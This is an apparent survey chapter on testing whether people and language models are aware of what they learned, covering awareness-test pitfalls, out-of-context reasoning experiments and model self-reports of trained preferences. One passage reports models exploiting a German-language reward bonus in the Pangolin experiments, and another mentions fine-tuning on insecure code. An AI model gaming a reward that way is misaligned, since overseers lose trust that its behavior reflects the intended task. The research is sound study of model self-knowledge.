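Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion requires a test of awareness to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge. Otherwise, people may do better on the behavioral task only because it detects the same knowledge better. Proving that a test detects everything is very hard. Experimenters can more easily give both tests the same materials, timing and surroundings, and change only the instructions. If people still succeed at the task and fail the awareness test, different reminders in the two tests cannot explain the result.

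Many experiments use much less sensitive tests. In a recall test, people have to produce the answer, while in a recognition test they only have to pick it out. Nelson compared the two in 1978 by giving people one test, then using the other to retest the items they had missed. People recognized items they had failed to recall, but they did not recall items they had failed to recognize. Open questions such as "What did you notice?" are recall tests, so a blank answer is weak evidence that a person noticed nothing.

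Experiments with artificial grammars suggest that how much people can report depends on how they are asked. In 1967 Arthur Reber had people memorize strings of letters that followed a set of hidden rules. They then sorted new strings by whether they followed the rules and got 79% right, but could not state the rules. Later experimenters asked simpler questions. Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau showed people pairs of letters and found that their sense of having seen a pair before corresponded fairly well to how often it had appeared. Zoltan Dienes and colleagues showed people the start of a string and asked which letters could come next. This test revealed more knowledge than free description did and was even more sensitive than the sorting task. Shanks and St. John concluded that people had mostly learned fragments of the strings and could report these when asked about them.

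An awareness test can also differ from the behavioral test in less obvious ways. Wardle, Mitchell and Lovibond (2007), in *Flavor evaluative conditioning and contingency awareness*, discuss a 1990 experiment in which people came to prefer a fruit flavor that had been mixed with sugar to one mixed with something bitter, but could not say which flavor had been mixed with which taste. They had tasted the drinks in a timed sequence during learning and when rating them, but could sip as they pleased in the awareness test. The awareness test also came last every time, so people might have forgotten what they knew.

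In the 1990 experiment, the experimenters also paired colors with the two tastes. People could report those pairings, so the awareness test could detect at least some knowledge. A later experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Kyla Brown matched the tasting procedure more closely and again found a preference that people seemed unable to explain. In Wardle and colleagues' experiments, however, only people who knew the pairings came to prefer the sweetened flavor. These conflicting results leave open whether the earlier participants were unaware.

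### People who are not sure enough to answer

On most tests, people also have to decide how sure they need to be before they claim to know something, a threshold psychologists call the response criterion. Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow studied its effects in the 19th century by applying two slightly different pressures to a person's finger and asking which was greater. People also rated their confidence from 0 to 3, where 0 meant no preference for either answer. Even when they chose 0, they were right more often than chance. If Peirce and Jastrow had only asked whether people felt a difference, they would have concluded that people could not tell the pressures apart.

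A strict threshold for answering "yes" can hide some of what a person remembers. Suppose that in a memory test, words feel familiar to varying degrees. New words have an average familiarity of 0 and studied words an average of 1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A cautious person who says "I saw that" only if a word's familiarity is above 1 misses half of the studied words. But the missed words have an average familiarity of about 0.20, compared with about −0.29 for the new words the person correctly rejects, so the person still has some memory of the words they missed.

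Lee, Berry and Shanks (2024), in *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, found that researchers overlook this in many studies. They compare brain activity or reaction times for studied items that participants missed and new items that participants correctly rejected, and attribute any difference to unconscious memory. That inference requires the two sets of items to feel equally familiar, and they usually don't. Measurement error widens the gap between them, but as the example shows, there can be a gap without any error.

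A forced choice avoids much of this problem. If people have to say which of two words they studied, they can use a faint feeling of familiarity without deciding whether it is strong enough to mention. But they might also choose correctly on a hunch, without being able to say why. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* discusses an experiment in which a distracting item appeared more often in one place than elsewhere, and people could identify that place. It concedes that unconscious knowledge might have guided their answers. But researchers had concluded that this kind of learning was unconscious because people failed such tests, so they cannot reasonably draw the same conclusion when people pass.

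That reply deals with the inconsistency but doesn't establish what a correct hunch shows. Sher and Winkielman (2014) argue that "unconscious influence" is observationally the same as a gap between what people can do and what they can report. They also think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for such a gap. If awareness just means knowledge that shows up in reports and similar tests, a person who can choose the right answer but can't volunteer it has some awareness. An experimenter should report both results instead of classifying the person as aware or unaware.

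### Asking at the right time and without steering the answer

Newell and Shanks add two further demands. The first, immediacy, is that experimenters should ask during the task or as soon as possible afterwards, before people forget. This is difficult with people because a question can draw their attention to its subject. In one experiment that Shanks and St. John describe, people seemed to be aware of 18% of the pairings when tested afterwards. The figure rose to 77% when the experimenters also asked during learning.

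Newell and Shanks also want answers to be free of influences that do not affect the behavior, such as a wish to please the experimenter or to look sensible. They call this demand reliability. In statistics, however, reliability means how consistently a test ranks people, and the word has that sense in the rest of this section. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people:

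$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{variance of true scores}}{\text{variance of true scores} + \text{variance of errors}}$$

If people took the test twice under the same conditions, a reliability of 1 would mean their two sets of scores agreed perfectly. A reliability of 0 would mean the differences in their scores were entirely due to chance.

### When a weak test finds nothing

Even when an experimenter asks the right question in the right way and people do not score significantly better than chance, the experiment may have been unlikely to detect awareness. Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, checked how common this problem is in research on contextual cuing. In these experiments people search for a letter T among many Ls. Some arrangements repeat, and people gradually find the T faster in those than in new ones.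 Afterwards the experimenters test whether people recognize the repeated arrangements or can guess where the T was.

Vadillo and colleagues reviewed 73 studies. In 78.5% of the statistical tests of awareness, people did not do significantly better than chance. Researchers had usually taken such results to mean that the learning was unconscious. But the other 21.5% of the tests were significant, far more than the 5% or less expected by chance if nobody were aware of what they had learned. In the 96 tests with enough published detail, people scored above chance by an average of 0.31 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). Without the significant results, the average was still 0.16 (0.10 to 0.22).

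The typical test had 16 participants. A study of that size has about a 21% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31, which is almost exactly how often the studies found one. Raising the chance to 80% would take 84 participants. Studies with longer awareness tests were also more likely to find awareness. If the average was above chance because journals prefer significant results, the less precise studies should have produced more significant results.

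Vadillo and colleagues argue that people could show such slight knowledge and still become much faster, because experimenters measure speed over hundreds of trials but awareness over only a few dozen. People also seem to learn only a few of the repeated arrangements. If someone knows two of twelve and guesses at the rest, a short recognition test will barely detect what they know.

Their reply shows that conscious knowledge could explain the faster searches, but not that it does. When they measured how strongly each test's results favored awareness or its absence, most favored absence, though never strongly. The pooled results are good evidence that many participants knew something. Vadillo and colleagues also conclude from them that this knowledge made people faster, but the evidence for that is weaker.

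### Picking out the unaware afterwards

If a group as a whole shows some awareness, experimenters often exclude everyone who scored above chance and look for learning in the rest. Shanks argues that the remaining people may still be aware, because of regression to the mean. A person's score depends partly on knowledge and partly on luck. People with the lowest scores tend to know less than the others, but they also tend to have been unlucky, so their scores would rise on average if they took the test again.

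Suppose a group takes a test with two options per question, so that guessing gives 50%. The group averages 60%, and the test has a reliability of 0.5. The experimenter selects everyone who scored 50% or less, and their average is 46%. Their expected true score is the group average plus a fraction of the distance from it, and the reliability determines the fraction:

$$60 + 0.5 \times (46 - 60) = 53$$

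The "unaware" group's expected score on a second test is therefore 53%, which is above chance. If the reliability were 0.9, the expected score would be about 47%, and the experimenter would have no reason to suspect hidden knowledge. The formula is only approximate for real tests, because the size of the errors can vary with how much people know.

Shanks also simulated 200 people whose awareness and speed both came from a single store of knowledge, plus random error. On average they were 101 milliseconds faster on familiar material. Those who scored at or below chance on the awareness test were still 64 milliseconds faster. An experimenter would have taken this as evidence of unconscious learning, although the simulation did not include any.

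Real participants behaved similarly. Shanks reanalyzed a contextual cuing experiment with 40 people and split its four-option awareness test into two halves. On the first half, 14 people scored at or below the chance level of 25%. On the second half, nine of them did better, two did worse and three scored the same, for an average gain of eight percentage points. The correlation between the two halves was only 0.37.

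The same problem affects the eyeblink experiments in which people without awareness learned when the tone and puff overlapped but not when there was a gap. With overlap, awareness and blinking were almost uncorrelated, so people selected for low awareness should have blinked about as much as everyone else. With a gap, the correlation was about 0.7, so people selected for low awareness should have blinked less. Shanks acknowledges that this does not explain why the correlations differed, and a supporter of two learning systems could say that their theory predicts the difference.

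Critics dispute how large the effect of regression usually is. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021), in *Regression to the Mean Does Not Explain Away Nonconscious Processing*, argue that Shanks overestimates it, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them. Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues (2023), in *Progressing, not regressing*, accept that the problem is serious and report that only 4 of 18 awareness tests reached a reliability of 0.7. But they point out that low reliability would also be expected if nobody knew anything, because people's scores would then differ only by luck. Low reliability alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a test is poor or everyone taking it is unaware.

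The simplest remedy, which Shanks recommends, is to use one awareness test to choose people and a separate one to estimate what they know. Leganes-Fonteneau, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding pitfalls*, propose counting people as unaware only if their answers give positive evidence of ignorance, rather than merely failing to show knowledge. Yaron and colleagues object that this often leaves too few people to detect a real effect. They instead estimate how much apparent unconscious learning could come from aware people misclassified as unaware, and check whether the observed effect is larger.

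### How noise hides a connection

Another common strategy is to test whether people who know more also show more learning. Malejka, Vadillo and colleagues (2021) note in *Correlation analysis to investigate unconscious mental processes* that a missing correlation encourages researchers to infer that the learning was unconscious. In one contextual cuing experiment that Shanks cites, the correlation was 0.14 and not significant, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.62. The data were therefore compatible with anything from a moderate negative relationship to a strong positive one.

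Noise causes a further problem, which a larger sample does not solve. If two measures contain independent random errors, the correlation between them will on average be weaker than the correlation between the things they measure:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose the true correlation between a model's preferences and its reports of them is 0.8. The reports have a reliability of 0.6, because the model's answers vary with how the question is put, and the measure of its choices has a reliability of 0.9. The observed correlation will be about

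$$0.8 \times \sqrt{0.6 \times 0.9} \approx 0.59$$

A researcher might conclude that a model describes itself only moderately well, even though much of the shortfall comes from the questions. Vadillo, Malejka and colleagues (2021) warn in *Raising awareness about measurement error in research on unconscious mental processes* that unreliable measures are especially misleading when researchers draw strong conclusions from the absence of a correlation.

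Dividing 0.59 by the square root recovers the true figure of 0.8, but only if the reliabilities are accurate and the errors are unrelated. The errors may well be related with language models. If a model tends to answer "A" whatever the question, and "A" usually stands for the same feature in both the choices and the questions about them, its choices and reports will agree more than they should. Experimenters can prevent this by shuffling the order of the options separately in each test.

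### Testing a language model

Experimenters have far more control over a language model than over a person, which makes some of these demands easier to meet:

| Demand | What is easier with a model | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the association that drives the behavior | Experimenters can inspect the training examples and design choices that separate rival rules | The examples may fit several rules, and the model could have learned any of them |
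| Give the knowledge a chance to show | They can ask in many formats and read the probability of every possible answer | A list of options may give the right answer away |
| Ask at the right time | They can question saved copies from any stage of training without affecting the training | A result for one copy may not hold after further training |
| Keep out irrelevant influences | Each question can go into a fresh context, so earlier answers have no effect | Wording and trained ways of talking about itself may change the answer |
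| Avoid weak tests | They can collect thousands of answers | Many answers to one question reveal little about other questions |
| Avoid selecting on luck | They can easily repeat a test with new questions | They may be tempted to choose from many models and prompts |

Experimenters can know what was in the training data without knowing what the model learned from it. Suppose they train a model to choose the cheaper of two flats, and in nearly every example the cheaper flat is also the smaller one. If the model reports that it prefers small flats, they may mark the answer wrong because they meant to teach it about price. The model could be in the same position as the people who went from "emeralds" to "rubies". To find out, the experimenters should have it choose between large cheap flats and small expensive ones. If it chooses the small expensive ones, its report was right.

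The probabilities of a model's answers can reveal learning that its most likely answer does not. Suppose a model learns to choose the more expensive flat. Before training, it gives the statement "I choose the more expensive flat" a probability of 20% and the opposite statement 80%. After training, the first statement has a probability of 40%. If the experimenters record only the most probable answer, they see the wrong one both times and conclude that the model cannot report its preference at all, even though training doubled the probability of the correct answer. Still, a user who asked the model would usually get the wrong answer, so the experimenters should not describe it as able to report the preference reliably.

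A developer may also have trained the model to describe itself in a certain way. An assistant that has learned to say it has no preferences may say so when asked "What kind of flat do you prefer?", even if it would answer "Which flat would you choose?" correctly. The answer about preferences then reflects its training in self-description more than its training on flats. Experimenters can ask about the same association in several ways, including some that avoid words such as "prefer" and "feel". If the answers conflict, the report depends on the wording, but the conflict alone doesn't show which answer is accurate.

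Most of the criticisms in this section concern experimenters who overlook awareness in people. Experimenters who test models can just as easily see self-knowledge where there is none. A model trained to choose cheaper flats may say that it looks for a low price, but anyone asked to guess would probably say the same. The right baseline is therefore how often the model gave that answer before training, or how often a model with no such training gives it, rather than 50% for two options. Experimenters can also train some copies to prefer cheaper flats and others to prefer more expensive ones, since a common-sense guess cannot be right for both. Another check is to ask the model about AI systems in general.

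Thousands of answers can also give a false sense of precision. Suppose a model's rate of correct reports varies from one wording to another with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If experimenters collect 1,000 answers to a single wording, their estimate of the model's typical rate has a standard error of about 10 points. If they instead collect 50 answers to each of 20 wordings, the total is still 1,000, but the standard error falls below 3 points. Similarly, 1,000 answers from one fine-tuned model are evidence about that model. To show that a kind of training generally produces knowledge that models can report, experimenters have to train several models separately.

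Selection biases these tests, as it does tests of people. If experimenters train 50 models and keep the dozen with the least accurate reports, those dozen will probably do better on new questions, and some may have had the knowledge all along. Conversely, if experimenters try 50 prompts and publish the one that draws out the most accurate reports, they should expect it to do worse next time. In both cases, they can use one set of questions to choose the models or prompts and another to measure the result.

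## Facts and rules that the training data never stated

To report a habit that its training examples never described, a model has to work out what the examples have in common. Researchers first tested this ability on latent facts, which the training data implies but never states, such as the identity of a city labeled "City 50337". These facts make a cleaner test than habits do, because a model can't get them right by repeating what AI assistants usually say about themselves.

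The ability is a form of out-of-context reasoning, which Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, defines as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning without that reasoning appearing in the context window. Suppose someone asks a model who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and tells it to answer immediately. To answer Camilo José Cela, the model has to connect Swift's birth in 1989 with the 1989 prize without writing down the year. Evans acknowledges that researchers often can't be sure whether a model reasoned or had memorized the answer, so they look for questions whose answers are unlikely to be stated directly in the training data.

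In the Nobel example, the training text stated both facts and the model only had to combine them, which is deduction. In induction, the training text contains only instances, and the model has to infer the fact or rule behind them. A model needs induction to report a habit it learned from examples.

### Using a fact that the training data stated

Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, ran an early test of deduction. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. The training text described one of them, Pangolin, as answering in German, but contained no examples of its answers. They then gave the models a question in English addressed to Pangolin and checked whether they replied in German.

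After training on 300 copies of one sentence describing each chatbot, GPT-3 behaved as described at most 6% of the time. The rate before fine-tuning was 2%, and the researchers attributed the difference to scoring errors. When they replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases, the rate rose to 17%. They did not establish why paraphrasing helped, but they noticed that a model trained on a fact in one word order often could not complete it in the other, so paraphrases may help partly by stating the fact in both orders.

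Models could repeat a description much more easily than they could act on it. Even the smallest ones eventually recalled what each chatbot was supposed to do. These models could state that Pangolin answers in German and still reply as Pangolin in English, which is the reverse of unaware conditioning.

The models did worse when they had to combine two documents. For example, some training texts linked the chatbot Pangolin to a company called Latent AI and others linked it to German, so a model had to answer questions to Latent AI's assistant in German. The best model scored 9% across the seven chatbots.

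A fact that a model rarely acts on can still affect what it learns next. Berglund and colleagues trained models on the descriptions, then rewarded them for writing film reviews in reply to a prompt that mentioned Pangolin. A positive tone earned up to 1 point, and writing in German earned 10. The models soon switched to German and ended with an average reward of 9.16. Other models, trained on the same text without the descriptions, never found the bonus and stayed at 0.94.

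The low scores from 2023 are a poor guide to current models. Evans notes that GPT-3 was much weaker than recent models at combining facts. He points to later tests by Ryan Greenblatt in which models chained two or three facts without writing any intermediate steps. The facts in those tests came from pre-training, where the same fact may appear in many forms, so the tests don't show that a model can combine facts equally well after learning them from a small fine-tuning set.

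Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested the opposite step, from behavior to description, with the newer GPT-4o. They fine-tuned it on descriptions of three chatbots, then showed it a conversation in which its supposed earlier replies followed one chatbot's habit, and asked for its name. When the replies were in German, as Pangolin's were described to be, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it saw no earlier replies. It could not identify the other two chatbots, one that gave wrong yes-or-no answers and one, Axolotl, that used words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini identified none of the three.

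Imran and colleagues also trained GPT-4o, in seven rounds, to use more and more words beginning with vowels. Over the first two rounds it became more likely to call itself Axolotl. This tendency then mostly declined, and by the sixth round it was lower than before the first, although the vowel habit was stronger. The model's descriptions of the habit followed much the same pattern. A tester who asked only at the end might have concluded that the model never connected its behavior with what it had read about Axolotl. The researchers suggest that it may have forgotten the earlier training, just as forgetting makes delayed questionnaires unreliable with people.

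### Inferring a fact that the training data only implied

Johannes Treutlein and colleagues tested induction in *Connecting the Dots*. They began with a hidden fact, or latent value, $z$, such as that City 50337 is Paris. From it they generated training examples $d_1, \dots, d_n$ and, by a different procedure, test questions $Q$:

$$d_1, \dots, d_n \sim \varphi_T(z) \qquad\qquad Q \sim \varphi_E(z)$$

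Here $\varphi_T$ and $\varphi_E$ are the procedures that produce the training examples and the test questions. In the city task, a training example gives the distance or direction between City 50337 and a known city such as Sydney. A test question asks which country City 50337 is in, or what people eat there. The model never trains on questions like these, so it can answer them correctly only by extracting $z$ from the training examples or by guessing.

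The researchers replaced the names of Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos with random numbers. They gave distances only to known cities at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no single example came close to revealing the hidden city. They also added random errors of up to 200 kilometers, which kept the model from matching the distances to ones it had memorized. They trained ten GPT-3.5 models, each on about 5,000 examples per hidden city.

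Guessing is a serious problem in this test because a model asked to name an unknown city may well say Paris. The untrained model isn't a good comparison for open questions, since it mostly refuses to answer. Treutlein and colleagues therefore created a baseline by shuffling the prompts. They asked about randomly chosen city numbers and recorded how often the model still said "Paris". If a model said it 56% of the time for City 50337 and 55% of the time for any other number, it would have a general bias toward Paris and no knowledge of City 50337. A model that learned nothing and always picked one of 19 possible answers would score 1/19, or about 5%, on both this baseline and the real test.

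They ran five tasks, and the models beat the baselines in each:

| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to infer | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city each number stands for | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | The definition of each function | Could define most of the simple functions, but struggled with complex ones |
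| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each of eight variables | Gave the right value a probability of about 80%, where chance is 50% |
| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions were in use | Poor, but above the baseline |
| Coins | Single flips of four coins | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, with information hidden in the probabilities |

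In the functions task, models could also find an input from an output, although they had been trained only to find outputs from inputs. They could define unusual functions such as $x + 883$, which makes it less likely that they relied on examples memorized in pre-training. But accuracy varied widely between similar functions, with models stating $x - 1$ correctly about 65% of the time and $x + 5$ essentially never. For $x + 5$, they often answered $x + 2$ or $x + 3$, so they seem to have learned that the function added a small number without being able to say which one.

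What a model learned in pre-training can also override the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues chose famous cities for this reason. The 56% figure therefore applies to answers the model was already inclined to give, and it would probably find stranger or less familiar facts harder to report.

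The mixture task tested whether models needed a name, such as "City 50337", to attach the hidden fact to. Each training example showed three inputs and outputs from one of two functions, without labeling the function or hinting that there were two. The models learned to produce the right outputs almost perfectly, but did only somewhat better than the baseline when they had to pick out the two functions from a list of five. Many habits that worry developers are likewise much easier for models to follow than to describe, because ordinary training data doesn't name them.

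A fine-tuned model might recall some of its training examples when asked a question and work out the answer then. To test this, Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that had not been fine-tuned, and did not let it write out any reasoning. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and no better than the baseline on cities, coins and parity. They concluded that the fine-tuned models had probably worked out the hidden facts during training. Newer models can also have trouble using information in a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found that openly available models could represent newly defined meanings internally but still struggled to act on them.

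GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models. On coins, parity and mixtures, it had learned the training task no better than GPT-3.5, so its advantage there came from making better use of what it had learned. GPT-4 was not tested on the fifth task, functions, because of the cost.

### The coins, and what a wrong answer can hide

In the coin task, each model trained on the results of single flips of four coins. Two coins were fair, one was biased toward heads, and one was biased toward tails. The biased coins landed on their favored side 70% of the time for half of the models and 80% for the other half. The researchers then told the model that someone had flipped the heads-biased coin 100 times, and asked whether 70 or 80 heads was more likely.

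Every model preferred the answer "80", whether it had trained on the 70% coin or the 80% coin, so the preferred answers didn't show which coin a model had trained on. But the models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. From these probabilities, Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and in all eight with GPT-4. Random guessing would get at least 22 of 24 right about twice in 100,000 tries, although choosing the cutoff after seeing the probabilities would make success easier.

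An observer needs at least 122 flips to distinguish the two coins with 90% confidence, so the models must have combined evidence from many separate training examples. A user who asked one of these models about its coin would have been told "80" whichever coin it was, so a test that recorded only the preferred answer would have failed Shanks and St. John's sensitivity criterion.

The scoring also raises a problem with the information criterion, because the models did not learn the biases the researchers meant to teach. On the training task, models given the 70% coin predicted heads about 82% of the time, and those given the 80% coin did so about 97% of the time. Nobody knows why, though the earlier training that turned these models into chat assistants may have made their predictions too extreme. If an accurate answer is one that matches what the model does, "80" was the better of the two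 options for every model, including those marked wrong.

That doesn't show that the models answered "80" because of how they predicted the flips, since they may just have been prone to giving that number. Treutlein and colleagues rescored the models' free-form estimates against the biases the models had actually learned, but the results were inconclusive because GPT-4's score went up and GPT-3.5's went down.

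### Rules that a model follows but cannot state

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, found a much wider gap between how a model behaves and what it reports. They had GPT-3 label strings of five words as true or false according to a simple rule, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". They fine-tuned it first on ordinary strings, then on strings with misspellings, changed capitals and other alterations designed to rule out similar rules. After this training, it labeled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten kinds of rule.

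The researchers then asked the model to state the rule, and it failed in all 200 free-form attempts. When they gave it two statements to choose from, it scored above 50% on six of the ten kinds of rule, though only narrowly on one. This might look like hidden knowledge, since people also recognize answers they can't recall.

The other four scores make that reading doubtful. The model chose the correct statement 84% of the time when the rule was that the string contained two particular words. But it scored only 17% when the rule was that the string did not contain a certain word, and only 8% when the rule was that the string did not start with a certain word. A model that had learned nothing about the rules should score near 50%, so scores this low suggest that it was biased toward some kinds of statement. For example, it may have tended to choose positive statements over negative ones, or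 statements that resembled the strings. The same bias would raise its score on other rules. Its average score across all ten rules was about 54%, little better than chance.

The gap could mean that GPT-3 had learned the rules without awareness. Sherburn and colleagues suggest one way this might happen, though they did not test it. Fine-tuning may only have attached a simple formula to the last stage of the model's processing, where the formula added up internal signals and output "true" or "false". Nothing would then connect the formula to the parts of the model that produce descriptions.

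A weakness in GPT-3 could explain the result just as well. Its prompt contained 32 labeled strings, both when it labeled a new one and when it had to state the rule, and the researchers found that a person needed only 16 to identify any of the rules. Because the prompt contained these examples, a correct statement would not have shown that the model was drawing on its training. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 stated only 7% of rules correctly, even on the three kinds that it labeled best, while GPT-4 stated 72% correctly on its own best three. GPT-3 seems to have been bad at putting any such rule into words, even when the prompt contained enough examples to identify it. If so, its failure to state the rules reveals little about what it learned from fine-tuning.

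Teaching GPT-3 to explain other rules helped a little. It could then sometimes state rules of a kind left out of that teaching, but only for three of the ten kinds, and its best score was 40%. Many of its wrong answers were partly right. For example, when the rule was that strings had to end with "sharp", it answered that they contained "sharp" and a noun. Marking only complete statements as correct would miss that it had found the right word.

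GPT-3 may also have been following a different rule that usually gave the same labels. Sherburn and colleagues read hundreds of the model's statements to see whether any described its behavior correctly but differed from the intended rule, and found none. GPT-3 was therefore unlike the people in Dulany's experiment, who could state the rule they were following. But it may have followed a different rule and been unable to state that one either. When the researchers left one type of alteration out of the training and tested the model on it, accuracy sometimes dropped. For formatting marks, such as asterisks around a word, accuracy stayed above 90% for only three of the ten kinds of rule. This suggests that the model's rule differed from the intended one in unusual cases, although the intended rule would still have described well how the model labeled ordinary strings.

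More recent work supports the general concern. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) points out that high accuracy doesn't establish that a model has learned the same rule as a person. It adds that a model may be unable to put its rule into words, like the people in Reber's experiments with artificial grammars. *J-Miner* (2026) compared two ways of summarizing the decisions of fine-tuned classifiers. Over five tasks, rules based on 32 words reproduced about 75% of the decisions, while a rule based on a single internal variable reproduced 80%, and 16 such variables reproduced 92%. So a model's rule can be short when written in its internal variables but have no equally short description in words. These tasks were less artificial than those of Sherburn and colleagues, whose rules all had a simple description in English.

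GPT-3 failed completely to state its rules, but not all newer models fail this way. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) reports that Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure computer code and found that the models could say that the code they wrote was insecure. However, "insecure" is a familiar idea with a familiar name, unlike a rule about the position of a word in a string, so a model that can report the first may not be able to report the second.

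### How the same process produces true and false conclusions

A model may be wrong when it states something its training data never stated. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models make both correct inferences and invented ones by the same process, linking things that appeared together in training.

Suppose a model trains on data about several people who live in France and speak French, and about Raul, who lives in France but whose language is not given. When asked what Raul speaks, the model answers French. If the data instead describe several people who live in France and program in Java, the model answers that Raul programs in Java. It extends both patterns to Raul, even though living in France is a good reason to expect someone to speak French but not to program in Java.

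Huang and colleagues tested this on five openly available models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They invented names and gave each one a fact, such as a city. For a fifth of the names, the training data also included a second fact that always went with the first. The researchers then asked the models for the second fact about the remaining names and ranked the candidate answers by probability, with the most probable at rank 0. There were five possible second facts, so a model that ranked these five above all other answers, but in random order, would place the right one at rank 2 on average.

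For real pairings of cities and languages, the average rank was between 0.00 and 0.13. The researchers also made up four sets of pairings, such as sports with kinds of music, and cities with the wrong languages. Across the five models, 17 of the 20 average ranks for these were better than 2, and four were below 0.2. The models did worse and were less consistent on the made-up pairings, presumably because pre-training either didn't support these pairings or contradicted them. But they needed very few examples, and four names per pairing could be enough.

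To explain this, Huang and colleagues studied a small language model with a single layer, in which information passes through two matrices in sequence. This model extended pairings to new names. A version with one matrix in place of the two did not, even though one matrix can represent anything that the two can. The results differed because training finds different solutions in the two versions. With two matrices, it tends toward a solution in which their product has a small nuclear norm, a measure of size that is lower when a few shared patterns account for the whole matrix.

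A simplified example shows why this fills in missing facts. Let the rows of a matrix stand for Ana and Raul, and the columns for "France" and "Java". The training data link Ana to both and Raul only to France:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

Training never specifies $x$, the link between Raul and Java. For values of $x$ from 0 to 1, the nuclear norm of $M$ is

$$\lVert M \rVert_* = \sqrt{4 + (1-x)^2}$$

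which is smallest at $x = 1$. Raul's row then matches Ana's, and the model concludes that Raul programs in Java. If training instead kept the sum of the squared entries small, the best value would be $x = 0$, and the model would draw no conclusion about him. Nothing in the calculation depends on whether the columns are "France" and "Java" or "France" and "French". The proof covers only the miniature model, but the experiments show the same pattern in full-sized ones.

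"Hallucination" is a slightly unfair word for the answer about Java. If everyone from France in a person's only source of information used Java, that person could reasonably guess that Raul does too. The model's mistake, if it is one, is to state the guess as confidently as a fact, so a reader can't tell from the wording whether the link behind it is sound or a coincidence of the training data.

The same uncertainty applies when a model describes itself. Betley and colleagues trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to act in other ways as though it came from the 19th century. Suppose a model trained to choose cheaper flats describes itself as careful with money. Training may have made it frugal in general, or the model may be adding a trait that usually goes with choosing cheap flats, and its description would be the same in either case. A developer can find out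 which it is by giving the model other choices between saving and spending, such as a cheap flight or a comfortable one.

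## Trained preferences: acting on them and stating them

A model that identifies City 50337 as Paris has inferred a fact about the world from examples. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) used the same method to test whether a model can infer something about its own choices. They fine-tuned models on economic decisions that were consistently risk-seeking or consistently cautious, without describing the pattern. The models could then report whether they tended to seek or avoid risk.

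*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* repeated the experiment with Gemma 2, Google's openly available model. After training on risky gambles, the model had to say in one word whether it preferred risk or safety, and to rate how much it liked risk from 0 to 100. With an adapter on a single layer, all its answers to the test questions matched its training. The researchers reported results for the layer that worked best, so a layer picked in advance might do less well.

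A report of risk-seeking is coarse because a model can lean only toward risk or away from it. Training on gambles might also make the word "risk" more probable without giving the model any detailed knowledge of how it chooses. A harder test would ask for something with many possible answers, most of them hard to guess.

### A hundred characters with random tastes

Plunkett and colleagues invented 100 characters that provide such a test. Jason Bourne, for instance, chose between central vacuum systems that differed in suction, noise, capacity, hose length and filtration. The researchers drew each character's five weights, one per feature, at random. A negative weight means the character wants less of that feature.

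They then used the weights to generate 50 example choices per character, 5,000 in all, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on these examples. Each example described two options and gave the letter of the one the character would pick, without stating the weights.

The rule behind the letters is a weighted sum. An option $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_5$ has the score

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \cdot \frac{x_i - \min_i}{\max_i - \min_i}$$

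where $p_i$ is the character's weight for feature $i$, and $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are the lowest and highest values that the feature can take. The fraction puts every feature on a scale from 0 to 1, so that square meters and dollars can go into the same sum. The character picks the option with the higher score.

Suppose that Macbeth is choosing between two flats and that the random draw has given him these weights:

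| Feature and its range | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size (40–140 m²) | 60 | 90 m² | 60 m² | 30 | 12 |
| Ceiling height (2.4–3.4 m) | −100 | 3.2 m | 2.6 m | −80 | −20 |
| Daylight (2–10 hours) | 50 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Distance to the station (0–2 km) | 20 | 0.5 km | 1.5 km | 5 | 15 |
| Monthly fee ($100–600) | −40 | $200 | $300 | −8 | −16 |
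| Total | | | | −15.5 | 3.5 |

Flat A's size is halfway up the range, so it gets 30 of a possible 60 points. Its high ceilings subtract 80 points, and Macbeth chooses flat B. The training example would contain the two descriptions and the letter B.

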